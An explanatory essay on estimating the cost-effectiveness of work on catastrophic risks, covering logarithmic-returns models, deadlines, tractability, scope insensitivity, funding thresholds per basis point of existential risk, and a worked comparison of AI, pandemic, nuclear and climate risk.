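The discussion of the formula includes an estimate for research on ageing. It assumes current spending of $1 billion a year, a benefit of 250 million years of healthy life annually, and a 20% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 300 times the past total. This gives a cost of about $114 per year of healthy life, close to Coefficient Giving's standard of $100. The result depends heavily on guesses, and Cotton-Barratt mentions that his previous estimate, for a conference talk, was a couple of orders of magnitude more favourable.

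He would also use it only where a solution within a decade or two is at least plausible. For example, it would overrate work on interstellar travel, which no amount of extra money is likely to produce soon.

### When there is a deadline

When a solution is needed to prevent a catastrophe, its value depends on whether it arrives in time. Finding out how to control advanced AI is worth nothing if it happens a week after we lose control of it. Fusion has no such deadline, so developing it a week sooner is worth an extra week of cheap energy.

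The same model can answer it with a small change, devised here as an illustration. Let Z be all the effort that anyone devotes to the problem before the deadline, and let p be the probability that D lies between x and y at all. The chance of a solution in time is p × ln(Z/x) / ln(y/x), so an extra dollar adds

p / (Z × ln(y/x)).

Suppose that Z is $10 billion, y is 10,000 times x, p is 50%, and a solution would remove a 10% risk of extinction. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, so one dollar raises the chance of a solution by 0.5 / ($10 billion × 9.21), or 5.43 × 10⁻¹². Multiplying by the 10% risk gives a reduction in extinction risk of 5.43 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar. At that rate, reducing the risk by one basis point costs about $184 million.

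The marginal price is $184 million per basis point. With x at $100 million, the whole $10 billion buys a 25% chance of removing the 10% risk, or 250 basis points at an average of $40 million each. A donor who used the average would expect more than four times the risk reduction that extra money would bring. Allowing for past failure matters less. If $1 billion of the $10 billion has already been spent without success, the marginal price falls to about $161 million.

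Future effort matters because D doesn't depend on who spends the money or when. An extra dollar makes the difference only if everyone's combined spending before the deadline would otherwise fall just short. Counting only the $1 billion already spent would give a price of $18 million, a tenth of the right figure. For AI safety, where donors' annual commitments have grown several-fold in two years, most of Z is still to come.

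Future funding is also hard to forecast. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that funders should probably spend more now. It cites a rough estimate that funding linked to effective altruism grew by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, and it names the FTX Foundation among the important funders. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the foundation lost its funding.

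Nobody knows when the deadline is, either. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive after the field has spent $1 billion, $10 billion or $100 billion in total. The average effect of a dollar spent now then corresponds to a price of about $50 million per basis point, and 90% of that effect comes from the earliest deadline, when there is least other work. Cotton-Barratt (2015) concludes in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early and on risks that might come early. Money that a donor saves for later has no effect if the deadline comes early.

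If AI agents multiply the field's effective effort by ten shortly before the deadline, Z is ten times larger and a basis point bought today costs $1.84 billion. This would be a strong argument against funding work that the agents could soon do just as well. It is a much weaker argument against funding work that people need to finish before they can trust the agents, such as methods for checking their output, because that work has its own earlier deadline and smaller Z.

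### Do real fields have logarithmic returns?

So far the logarithm has come from ignorance about a single problem. In a research field, which contains many problems, the results themselves may follow a logarithmic curve.

Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a field with 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes one unit of work, and each problem after that takes 5% more than the one before. If researchers start with the easiest, 100 units of work solve 36 problems, 200 solve 49, 400 solve 62, 800 solve 76 and 1,600 solve 90, so each doubling solves 13 or 14 more. If researchers can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once, returns diminish more slowly. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units then cuts the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4, whereas a logarithmic curve would halve it.

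The result holds only if the problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and their difficulty is mostly unrelated to the value of solving them. It also fails if one discovery matters far more than all the others. AI safety may depend on one such discovery, in which case the single-problem model suits it better.

If returns are logarithmic, exponentially growing resources should produce steady progress, and there is some evidence of this in real fields. Cotton-Barratt found that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reported this pattern in 1978, based on counts of first-rate scientific discoveries. The number of new drugs approved in the US each year has also stayed roughly level while research spending has risen sharply, although there may be other reasons for that. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) supports the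 claim in its title with evidence that includes a list of mathematical conjectures proved since 1960.

Mathematics looks like a good place to test this, because a conjecture has a clear starting date and a clear solution. Thomas Kwa, whose argument about tractability comes next, noted that mathematicians seem to prove a constant share of open conjectures each year, even though the number of mathematicians grows exponentially. But *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) concluded that there were too few data and that the growth in the number of mathematicians hid the true pattern. The paper could not reject a constant rate of 1% a year, which would mean an average wait of 100 years, but with so little data, this is weak support for such a simple model.

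Returns to effort may diminish more slowly in new fields than a logarithmic curve implies. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in young ones, though it counted leading contributors rather than progress itself. If total effort grows tenfold, the value of the next dollar falls to a tenth on a logarithmic curve but only to about a third on a square-root curve. Open Philanthropy's 2021 model of GiveWell's grants used a still flatter curve, on which the value would fall to about 42%. A donor who applies the logarithmic curve to a young field such as AI safety may therefore overestimate how much the field's growth has reduced the value of giving.

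### How much can tractability vary?

On the log-uniform model, doubling the effort raises the chance of success by

p × ln 2 / ln(y/x).

For a problem that is certainly solvable, this is 15% if y is 100 times x, and 3% if y is 10 billion times x. Vastly greater uncertainty about the difficulty therefore lowers tractability only fivefold. A hundredfold difference in tractability between two problems usually has to come from p, or from knowing that the current effort is far from enough.

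Kwa reaches a similar conclusion without the formula. His baseline is a problem that one doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same chance. Kwa thinks that 1,000 times the resources would give humanity a much better chance than that at almost anything possible, including a Mars colony. A single doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and important problems that easy rarely stay unsolved. The tractability of most problems worth considering should therefore lie within a hundredfold range, compared with the ten-thousandfold range in 80,000 Hours' table.

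This helps answer a common objection. Someone may accept that one cause is 300 times larger than another but suggest that the larger one could easily be 100 times less tractable. Kwa answers that this is a strong claim that needs a reason.

He lists three possible reasons. The problem may have linear returns, like the pile of trash in the earlier example. It may be impossible, as teleportation may be, or nobody may have a plan for solving it. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity for this last reason, even though anyone who succeeded would have won prizes.

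These exceptions may apply to much of the work on catastrophic risks. One commenter guessed that attempts to influence the very long-run course of human culture vary in tractability by at least six orders of magnitude, because there is so little feedback on what works. Another looked for groups that help people adapt to extreme heat and found none to fund. Doubling a tiny budget achieves little if no organisations exist to spend it.

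The hundredfold rule can also lead to a mistake that *ITN 201* calls the cause-stuffing pump. For example, someone might redefine a project to vaccinate 100 people so that it includes another 100,000 people in a war zone whom no one can reach. The problem is now about 1,000 times larger and just as neglected. If the estimator assumes that tractability can't have fallen more than a hundredfold, the project looks ten times better, though the money would still go to the same 100 people. A cause such as "preparing for advanced AI" can grow in the same way without anyone intending it.

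In 2022 Kwa also gave the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a very hard problem that people would have a good chance of solving with 1,000 times the resources. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's AI model, Claude. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that, a day later, two independent groups said they were fully confident in the proof. Some forecasters had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035, and in October the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might solve it by 2050.

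The proof fits Kwa's guess, but it is only one case. Nobody has measured how many doublings of effort it took, since AI changed what an hour of work or a dollar can do. A computer can also check a proof, whereas nothing comparable can certify that a powerful AI system is safe. People also hear more about successes than failures. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, notes that OpenAI's model solved ten long-standing problems for under $2,000 each, but OpenAI did not say how many others it had spent $2,000 on without success. Ten solutions would be a 50% success rate if it had tried 20 problems, but 1% if it had tried 1,000.

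### When the estimator knows more

In a later comment on Kwa's argument, Cotton-Barratt stressed that the logarithmic model is mostly a way to express ignorance, and that anyone who understands how a particular problem works should depart from it.

His example is the search for a COVID-19 vaccine, on which nobody had spent anything when the disease appeared. Someone who assumed that the necessary spending was log-uniform between $1 million and $1 trillion would give every doubling a 5% chance of success, including the one from $1 million to $2 million. That is absurd because $2 million could never pay for getting a vaccine to billions of people. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion could make a real difference.

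Small early grants can still be valuable if they attract later funding, which sometimes makes returns roughly logarithmic again. Cotton-Barratt did not think this would have applied here, because governments were obviously going to spend far more than $2 million whatever the first funder did.

The opposite case is a problem with a slow but reliable solution. If a known method costs $100 billion and researchers hope to find a cheaper one, the chance of success rises gradually as spending approaches $100 billion, then jumps to 100%.

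### Work that may do harm

Extra effort sometimes makes things worse, but in all these formulas its effect is positive or, at worst, zero. One of Kwa's commenters reported that Luke Muehlhauser, an AI grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, thought almost all the AI governance projects he looked into were as likely to do harm as good.

If a project has a probability q of reducing risk by h, and otherwise increases it by g, its expected effect is

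q × h − (1 − q) × g.

The expected effect is zero if the project is equally likely to help or harm and the possible benefit and harm are the same size. If the project is 60% likely to help, the expected effect is a fifth of h, which would raise the $184 million price to about $920 million. If, at those odds, the possible harm is also twice as large as the possible benefit, the project increases risk on average. Uncertainty about whether the project helps or harms can therefore matter more than uncertainty about the difficulty, because no logarithm reduces its effect on the estimate.

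Safety research could do harm by making AI systems more useful and so bringing dangerous ones sooner. In the deadline model, suppose the field is spending $1 billion a year when the deadline arrives. If a $1 million grant brings the deadline forward by nine hours, the field loses about $1 million of other people's work, which cancels the grant's benefit. If companies invest $300 billion a year in AI, they invest $1 million in under two minutes, so the grant would have to speed up AI about 300 times as much as ordinary investment of the same size to do that. Training chatbots on human ratings, a method that safety researchers helped to develop, may have exceeded that ratio because it made the products so much more useful, but most grants probably fall far below it.

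Efforts to reduce the other risks can also backfire. A paper on how a virus could evade vaccines helps defenders prepare, but an attacker can also learn from it what to try. Missile defences might save cities in a nuclear war, or might lead the other side to build more warheads.

Funders may do well to pay for a study of whether a project would help or do harm before they go ahead. If a project has a 60% chance of producing a benefit of size h and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, the expected effect of going ahead is 0.2h. With a reliable study, a funder could go ahead only if the project would help, which would triple the expected effect to 0.6h. Such studies are hard to do for political work, but a few critical reviews by people who oppose the project cost very little.

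### One task for each risk

Developing a method for detecting hidden goals in advanced AI systems fits the deadline model well, because the difficulty of the research is unknown and the method has to be ready in time. Widening the range of difficulty from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 100 million would only double the $184 million price, but lowering p from 50% to 5% would raise it to $1.84 billion. Kwa's third exception could apply here. In 2022 another of his commenters cited a statement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, saw no promising approach to the core problem. An estimator would therefore learn more by asking researchers whether they have a plan than by asking how many more years they need.

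One way to prepare for pandemics is to develop a vaccine against a whole family of viruses. In an invented example, the research might cost anything from $100 million to $10 billion, while the factories would cost a fairly predictable $5 billion. If the factories have to be funded first, doubling the budget from $2.5 billion to $5 billion achieves nothing, but doubling it from $6 billion to $12 billion raises the chance of success from 50% to 92%. A small donor could still help by paying for research if a government is likely to build the factories.

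An agreement between the US and Russia to take missiles off high alert would reduce the risk in every year that it lasted, so the formula for solving a problem sooner fits better. In the earlier illustration, the annual risk of a global catastrophe from a war between them was 0.19%. Suppose an agreement would remove a tenth of that, or 1.9 basis points a year. Suppose also that campaigners spend $50 million a year and have a 30% chance of succeeding by the time their total spending reaches 100 times what it is now. A basis point of catastrophe risk (not extinction risk) would then cost about $400 million to remove. The model fits politics less well than research, because campaigners may never succeed, and a later government can withdraw from an agreement but can't undo a discovery.

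Many climate technologies follow an *experience curve*, in which each doubling of production cuts the cost by a fixed percentage. If each doubling cut the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity by 20%, getting from the 2024 price of $7.50 a kilogram to $2 would take about six doublings, or 60 times the production. The early doublings are cheap. Capturing carbon dioxide from the air is still such a small industry that a few donors could help to double it, while doubling the world's solar production would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Whether the early doublings are worth funding depends on how fast costs fall, and the tournament's forecasters expected the cost of hydrogen to fall faster than it did.

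## Checking effects too small for intuition

In the deadline illustration for AI safety, one dollar lowered extinction risk by 5.43 × 10⁻¹³. If the exponent had been −10 or −16, few readers would have noticed. A whole career has a larger effect, but it may still lower the risk by only one in a million or one in a billion, and both numbers are too small to grasp intuitively. Counting only people alive today, a reduction of one in a million saves about 8,200 lives in expectation, and one in a billion saves about eight.

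Experience doesn't correct the mistake either. A researcher who believes the first number when the second is true will never find out, because whether the world survives will almost certainly have nothing to do with that researcher's career.

### One life and ten thousand

*Scope insensitivity* means that people's concern doesn't grow in proportion to what is at stake. In the best-known test, researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds, changing only the number of birds. According to *Scope Insensitivity*, the groups answered $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

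That experiment has two weaknesses. The questionnaires also gave the deaths as a share of the region's birds ("much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent"), so people may have reacted to percentages that all sounded small. Exxon also paid for the work after its 1989 oil spill, when it expected to dispute such surveys in court. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* counts over 30 tests that compared separate groups in this way, so the case should not rest on the bird experiment alone.

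Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) asked 25 people in Britain to imagine being a government minister with up to £100,000 for each of 12 flood projects. On average they gave £13,175 to save one British life. For a project that would save 10,812 British lives, they gave £7.04 per person, or about £76,000. That is about six times as much money for nearly 11,000 times as many lives. The budget cap explains part of this, since even a participant who spent everything could give only £9.25 per person. But the average had already fallen to £721 per person for a project that would save 32 lives, where only two or three participants reached the cap.

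The same people then lay in a brain scanner and read headlines about real groups at risk of death. Their neural responses to possible losses of lottery credits grew with the size of the loss, but their responses to threats to British lives shrank as the number of people at risk rose. The study was small and the money hypothetical, but it suggests that someone who judges catastrophes by how they feel may rate a larger one as less serious than a smaller one.

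Small probabilities cause similar trouble. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, told people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant, and concluded that people need fairly rich context, such as comparisons with other risks, to tell low probabilities apart. In a public survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, answers were a million times lower when people gave odds than when they gave percentages. Practice at forecasting may help, but nobody knows how much. An employee of the institute said that forecasting low probabilities is very little studied.

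The remedies below all replace the tiny number with something of ordinary size that people can argue about.

### Starting from the whole field

*How much does work in AI safety help the world?* sets out a method of Cotton-Barratt's for estimating what one more researcher achieves. The estimator avoids asking directly for one person's chance of preventing a catastrophe, and instead estimates:

1. the total risk from advanced AI, given all the safety work that others will do
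2. how many people will be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrive
3. what share of the bad outcomes a field twice that size would avert.

To use invented numbers, if the risk is 10%, 10,000 people work on it, and doubling that workforce would cut the risk by a relative 5%, then the extra 10,000 people would lower the risk by half a percentage point. Each of them would lower it by an average of one in two million.

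One reader objected that this only replaced one confusing question with two. The reply, which seems right, was that people find it much easier to say what range is reasonable for the new questions. Someone who has never thought about one-in-two-million chances may still have a view on whether doubling a field would prevent 5% of disasters or 50%.

The post also suggests a minimum chance of averting catastrophe for a career to be worth considering. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they may have a lot of influence over the future. If a career seems to have much less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting catastrophe, there are probably better uses for one person's share of that influence. The invented example exceeds this very low threshold by a factor of 5,000.

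A simpler version divides what a field has already achieved by its size. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* supposes that 350 people had cut existential risk by 10 percentage points, which gives an average reduction of 286 in a million per person. But someone deciding whether to join the field needs to know the marginal effect of one more person.

If returns are logarithmic, the correction is easy to derive. Let z be the field's total effort so far and z₀ the effort at which it began to make progress. Total progress is then a × ln(z/z₀) for some constant a, so the average per unit of effort is a × ln(z/z₀) / z. The next unit adds a/z. Dividing one by the other gives

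marginal effect = average effect / ln(z/z₀).

In a field that has grown 1,000-fold, the next person achieves about a seventh of the average, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9. A poor guess about z₀ has little effect on this estimate, since the divisor is 4.6 for hundredfold growth and 13.8 for millionfold growth.

*Microdooms* also has a logarithmic model, in which 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 percentage points and the 351st person contributes 49 parts in a million. Almost all of the gap between 286 and 49 comes from this correction, not from a disagreement about AI. Because the model starts counting from one person, the correction divides 286 by the natural logarithm of 350, which is 5.9, giving about 49.

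A typical person's impact may also be well below the average. If a tenth of the researchers account for 90% of the impact, as *Microdooms* assumes in another of its models, the median researcher removes 31 parts in a million while the mean stays at 286. Both corrections together give about five parts in a million, roughly a fiftieth of the figure from simple division.

None of this checks the 10 percentage points that *Microdooms* assumed. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* shows how much the result depends on that input. Its middle case has a 50% chance that 2,500 researchers cut the risk by 5 percentage points, an expected reduction of ten parts in a million per researcher. Its low case has a 1% chance that 10,000 researchers cut it by one percentage point, or one part in 100 million per researcher. The results differ by a factor of 1,000. The number of researchers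 accounts for a factor of four and the field's expected total effect for the other 250, so two people who disagree this much can see which inputs to discuss.

### Working back from one person

The same multiplication can test someone else's estimate. Suppose a training programme makes the modest-sounding claim that each of its graduates will cut extinction risk by 0.001 percentage points. If 10,000 people worked in the field and each did as much, together they would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, more than three times the total risk that the tournament's AI experts estimated.

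The claim looks even less plausible if it describes the next person to join. If returns are logarithmic and the field has grown 1,000-fold, earlier people achieved about seven times as much on average as the next person would, so the field would already have reduced the risk by nearly 70 percentage points.

The check also catches estimates that are too low. If each of the 10,000 people cuts the risk by one in a billion, the whole field achieves a tenth of a basis point. Paying them $150,000 a year for ten years would cost $15 billion, or $150 billion per basis point. Someone who believes that estimate should not recommend the career. An exceptional person could do far better than the field's average, so the check works best on claims about typical people or large programmes.

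Readers can easily miss a large error in an estimate like this. In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) estimated that one new researcher does as much good as giving GiveWell's charities $5.1 million a year. Hazem used a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe and attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of skilled forecasters. Readers praised the analysis and debated its assumptions, but nearly six weeks passed before a member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group's published figure was 25%, about 33 times as high.

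Nobody could have spotted this error from the $5.1 million, because people have no intuition for what that figure should be. Hazem also assumed that doubling the field of about 1,100 people would remove 5% of the risk. If the risk is 0.75%, another 1,100 people would cut it by 0.04 percentage points, and if it is 25%, they would cut it by 1.25 points. A forecaster who believed the risk was 25% would have been much more likely to notice the error if the post had led with the percentage-point reduction.

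### Comparing projects and counting nearer results

A funder often needs to know only which of two projects is better. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026) reviews ten ways of judging existential risk projects. SoGive, a charity adviser, commissioned the review, which NunoSempere wrote some years before posting it. NunoSempere rejects randomised trials, natural experiments and *Shapley values* (which divide credit among everyone whose help was needed) as impractical, and also rejects scoring rubrics, because a project with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as good.

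NunoSempere would use expert intuition in moderation and is wary of copying other funders. Those funders may have different constraints, and if they all defer to one another, a good project can go unfunded because each assumes the others know something bad about it. The review rates direct estimates of risk reduction and comparisons between projects as "maybe", and fully recommends only estimating intermediate outputs and setting thresholds.

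To compare projects, the funder asks several people how many times better one is than another and places all the projects on a single scale. Checking the answers against each other can also reveal mistakes. Suppose a grantmaker thinks project A is worth three of B, B is worth five of C, and A is worth 60 of C. The first two answers imply that A is worth only 15 of C, a quarter of his third answer. He can revise whichever answer he trusts least, or spread the error evenly across all three, which makes A worth about 4.8 of B and B about 7.9 of C. The scale is purely relative, but a believable price per basis point for any one project gives a price for the others too.

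Intermediate outputs are results that appear soon enough to measure, such as quality-adjusted research papers or people trained. NunoSempere suggests comparing applicants who barely got into a fellowship with those who barely missed it. In an invented case, 40% of the barely accepted work in the field two years later, compared with 25% of the barely rejected. The fellowship should claim credit only for the 15-percentage-point difference, not the full 40%. At $60,000 per fellow, each additional researcher costs $400,000.

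With 50 people in each group, the difference of 15 points has a standard error of about 9, so the fellowship would have to pool several years of applicants before anyone could be confident that it had an effect. The funder would also still have to decide how many papers are worth one extra researcher, which again requires relative comparisons.

### Three thresholds

A threshold asks less of an estimate. If a project's price is clearly above or below some limit, the funder can decide without knowing the exact price. NunoSempere proposes three limits per basis point of existential risk, using extinction as a simplification:

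| Price per basis point | How it was built | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| About $5 million | All the money available for reducing existential risk, divided by all the risk | Fund anything cheaper with enthusiasm |
| $27 million (median) | What the AI safety field has cost, divided by the risk it has removed | Fund anything cheaper; otherwise AI safety research is a better buy |
| About $3 billion | The largest project humanity could mount, divided by a 100% risk | Reject anything more expensive |

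NunoSempere derived the $5 million figure from $3–15 billion of funding and a 7–30% risk over roughly the next century. Dividing the midpoints, $9 billion by 1,850 basis points, gives $4.9 million per basis point. He reasoned that spending all the funding to bring the risk to zero would be a good outcome. The calculation does not show that anyone can buy risk reduction at that price, and a project that costs more may still be the best one available, so the threshold can be used to approve projects but not to reject them.

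The threshold also rises as funding increases. If a tenth of the $370 billion in AI-linked philanthropic assets went to reducing existential risk, the midpoint would become $46 billion and the threshold about $25 million.

The $27 million figure comes from the top-down method. NunoSempere guessed that the AI safety community had removed between 0.01 and 2 percentage points of risk. He also guessed that it had 300 to 10,000 members, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and had worked for three to seven years on average. For instance, 2,000 people at $100,000 a year for five years cost $1 billion. If they removed 40 basis points (0.4 percentage points) of risk, each basis point cost $25 million. The model includes only benefits, although NunoSempere accepts that the community may have done harm by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become.

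Most of the simulated prices for one basis point of risk reduction fall between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion, but their mean is about $94 billion because the field achieved almost nothing in a few simulations. A donor who wants the most expected risk reduction should average the basis points bought per dollar, rather than use the mean or median price. The model's average is 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or one basis point for about $7.4 million.

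Two corrections would instead raise the price. Donors spent about $500,000 per person working on alignment and control in 2025, which would raise it fivefold. The $27 million is also an average over the field's history, and if the field had grown 1,000-fold, the marginal price would be about seven times higher, at roughly $185 million. (This matches the price from the deadline formula only by coincidence, since the inputs there were invented.) A funder who rejected a pandemic project at $100 million per basis point because AI safety research costs $27 million could easily be wrong.

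The $3 billion figure is based on an imagined "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 to 100 million people, paid $20,000 to $200,000 a year, for 5 to 50 years and takes the risk from 100% to zero. Thirty million people at $60,000 a year for 17 years would cost about $31 trillion, or $3.1 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points. If a proposal costs more than that per basis point, scaling it up could not solve the problem even if all of humanity supported it. NunoSempere concedes that a small group that cares more about the future could rationally pay more than civilisation would, but still treats a higher price as a warning sign of gross inefficiency.

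That range is also wide, from $400 million to $23 billion. A proposal at $5 billion deserves suspicion, and one at $100 billion can be dropped.

### Where the published prices come from

In November 2021 the researcher Linchuan Zhang asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how much money they would trade for a 0.01% reduction in existential risk. These are some of the answers, with two other figures from the period:

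| Price per basis point | How the person or group got there |
|---|---|
| $25–50 million | Asked what sum they would be equally reluctant to pay or to take away from existing work |
| $34–340 million | Worked back from Todd's guess about how much better a long-term fund is than global health grants |
| $100 million to $1 billion | Zhang's own answer, based partly on one project that funders had come round to |
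| $154 million | Guessed how much the risk would rise if funders lost $2 billion |
| About $1 billion | Gut feeling |
| $3.5 billion | Multiplied 700,000 expected lives by $5,000 each |
| $20 billion | Open Philanthropy's figure of $200 trillion per world saved |
| $70 billion or more | NunoSempere's earlier answer, which also counted future people, discounted at 5% a year |

The highest price is 2,800 times the lowest, but much of that spread arises because the answers address different questions. The last three are break-even prices, like those worked out earlier, above which health charities become the better choice. The others mostly concern what money can buy or the price at which a funder with a limited budget should stop. NunoSempere compares this to buying headphones. A good pair might be worth $6,000 to someone, but that is no reason to pay $6,000 when excellent ones cost under $500.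 Likewise, a funder should look for the cheapest way to reduce existential risk by a basis point, however much that basis point is worth.

After sorting, the answers still range from $25 million to $1 billion, and they are not independent. The person who gave $34–340 million said the method behind that figure was wrong because it assumes that Todd's guess is correct and converts it into a price. Thomas Kwa worked back from Zhang's answer to get a set of prices. One charity evaluator then took the median of the published guesses, about $1 billion, as a tentative standard. In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that the original numbers were off-the-cuff, and worried that people were relying on them too much. Someone who found these figures separately might think that several people had agreed, when some had only repeated one another.

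The person who gave the lowest answer used a method worth copying. They first asked themselves what sum would comfortably buy a basis point, and answered $50 million if the money was well directed. They then asked whether they would take $100 million away from existing work in exchange for one basis point. They certainly would not, and asking this second question halved the estimate.

Even the conversions need checking. NunoSempere reports that, under the default settings of a Rethink Priorities model, $8–20 billion buys a 0.6% reduction in risk, at a cost of $1.6–4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the cost should be $133–333 million per basis point. Either an input or the conversion is wrong by a factor of about 80. The reported cost is below the most demanding threshold, while the recalculated cost is far above the $27 million threshold.

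### False precision

Errors like that will lead many people to conclude that a price per basis point is false precision and that funders should rely on their judgement. NunoSempere partly agrees, and warns that anyone who pushes such estimates far enough may stop trusting them.

The usual reply is that a decision implies a number even if nobody writes it down. Someone who gives $1 million to AI safety instead of malaria charities forgoes saving about 200 lives, at $5,000 per life saved. Counting only deaths among people alive today, the choice makes sense only if the grant cuts extinction risk by at least one in 41 million. An expert who approves one grant and rejects another by instinct is relying on what NunoSempere calls an implicit bar for funding. Writing that bar down would let others check it.

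This is a good reason to write the number down, but it doesn't make the number accurate. The donor's choice implies only a minimum, and showing a guess to three digits in a spreadsheet doesn't make it more reliable. In the discussion of *Microdooms*, one commenter cited Karnofsky's 2011 argument that people should not take expected-value estimates literally, even unbiased ones. GiveWell, which has much better feedback than AI safety does, still treats its own estimates with caution.

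One way to follow that advice is to pull a surprising estimate back towards what similar projects cost. Imagine that typical projects cost $100 million per basis point and usually fall within a factor of ten of that. A new estimate puts one project at $1 million, but estimates of this kind are often wrong by a factor of 100. If both spreads are standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, the new estimate gets a weight of

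1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2.

The project looks two orders of magnitude better than usual, so the funder should credit it with 0.4 of an order of magnitude, which gives a price of about $40 million. If the estimate were reliable to within a factor of ten, its weight would be one half and the price would be $10 million. Better evidence about the project can therefore matter as much to the funder as a more favorable estimate.

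Small differences between two such prices mean very little. Hazem's hunch is that people comparing careers this way should act only when one price is at least five times the other. Even that threshold may be too low, since a 33-fold error remained in Hazem's own estimate for nearly six weeks.

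## A worked comparison of AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change

If every probability in a comparison is ten times too high, the ranking stays the same. An estimator can therefore rank AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change without a reliable probability for any of them, as long as the estimates are all too high or all too low by a similar factor.

The illustration below estimates how much an extra $10 million a year, kept up until 2100, would lower each risk. These are the inputs:

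| Risk | Spending per year | Global catastrophe by 2100, low and high | Extinction by 2100, low and high |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $2 billion | 2.13%, 12% | 0.38%, 3% |
| Pandemics | $10 billion | 1.8%, 3.85% | 0.012%, 1.01% |
| Nuclear war | $3 billion | 4%, 8% | 0.074%, 0.55% |
| Climate change | $1,600 billion | 0.6%, 3% | 0.01%, 0.1% |

For the first three risks, the low figures are the superforecasters' medians from the 2022 tournament (XPT), and the high ones come from specialists in each subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's 13 nuclear experts gave a median of 8% for a nuclear catastrophe. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the high pandemic figures come from only seven people. These figures include natural as well as engineered pandemics, because the $10 billion is meant to prevent both.

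The climate row is the weakest because the tournament had no climate question. Its catastrophe figures are the invented totals from the earlier table of warming levels. For extinction, the low figure is 1 in 10,000, from Benjamin Hilton, then a researcher at 80,000 Hours, and the high figure is Toby Ord's 1 in 1,000. Both are estimates of existential catastrophe, which need not kill everyone, so they are slightly too high for extinction.

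All four risks get the same tractability, which is Kwa's baseline of 10% of the problem solved per doubling of resources. The reduction in risk is then

risk × 10% × ($10 million / annual spending).

For a global catastrophe with the low inputs, this gives:

- AI: 2.13% × 10% × (10 / 2,000) = 10.7 in a million
- Pandemics: 1.8% × 10% × (10 / 10,000) = 1.8 in a million
- Nuclear war: 4% × 10% × (10 / 3,000) = 13.3 in a million
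- Climate change: 0.6% × 10% × (10 / 1,600,000) = 0.004 in a million

The other three runs only change the first number in each line. Here are all four, in chances per million:

| Risk | Catastrophe, low | Catastrophe, high | Extinction, low | Extinction, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10.7 | 60 | 1.9 | 15 |
| Pandemics | 1.8 | 3.9 | 0.012 | 1.0 |
| Nuclear war | 13.3 | 26.7 | 0.25 | 1.8 |
| Climate change | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.00006 | 0.0006 |

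AI ranks first in three of the four runs, and nuclear war is slightly ahead of it in the fourth. Pandemics rank third and climate change last in all four.

The tournament's participants reached a similar result by judgement, giving AI the largest share of an extra $10,000. Hadshar also reports how they would divide $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on these risks. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest share of that money to nuclear war and the second largest to AI.

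These answers are consistent. If returns are logarithmic and tractability is equal, the best way to divide a whole budget is in proportion to the size of each risk. Ord recommends this rule in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. With the low catastrophe figures, nuclear war would get 47% of the money, AI 25%, pandemics 21% and climate change 7%. But the next dollar should go wherever spending is furthest below its ideal share, and preventing nuclear war already gets more money than AI safety.

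The figures per million dollars are useful only for comparing the risks. An extra $10 million a year until 2100 costs $740 million in total, and the calculation spreads every risk evenly over the century. If nearly all of the risk from AI falls in the next ten years, a donor could stop after ten years and $100 million, so AI would look about seven times better per dollar than it does here.

### Changing one input at a time

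AI's rank in the catastrophe runs depends on which spending figure we use. Donors and government institutes spent about $670 million on AI safety in 2025, a third of the 2026 figure. Using the 2025 figure triples AI's results and puts it first in all four runs. If we instead add $3 billion for safety work inside AI companies to the 2026 figure, nuclear war comes first in both catastrophe runs, although AI still leads on extinction by a factor of three.

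Pandemics rank third largely because the comparison uses a spending figure of $10 billion, which is an upper limit. 80,000 Hours once estimated the same spending at $1–2 billion. At $1.5 billion, pandemics rank almost level with nuclear war in both catastrophe runs and well ahead of it in the high extinction run.

The catastrophe runs also count a disaster that kills 10% of people the same as one that kills 80%. Counting expected deaths corrects this. If every catastrophe short of extinction kills 10% of humanity, an extra dollar spent on AI risk prevents 1.8 times as many deaths as one spent on nuclear risk with the low inputs, and 4.5 times as many with the high inputs. If nuclear catastrophes typically kill 40% because of famine, the dollar spent on nuclear risk prevents twice as many deaths as the one spent on AI risk with the low inputs, but the AI dollar still prevents 1.7 times as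 many with the high inputs.

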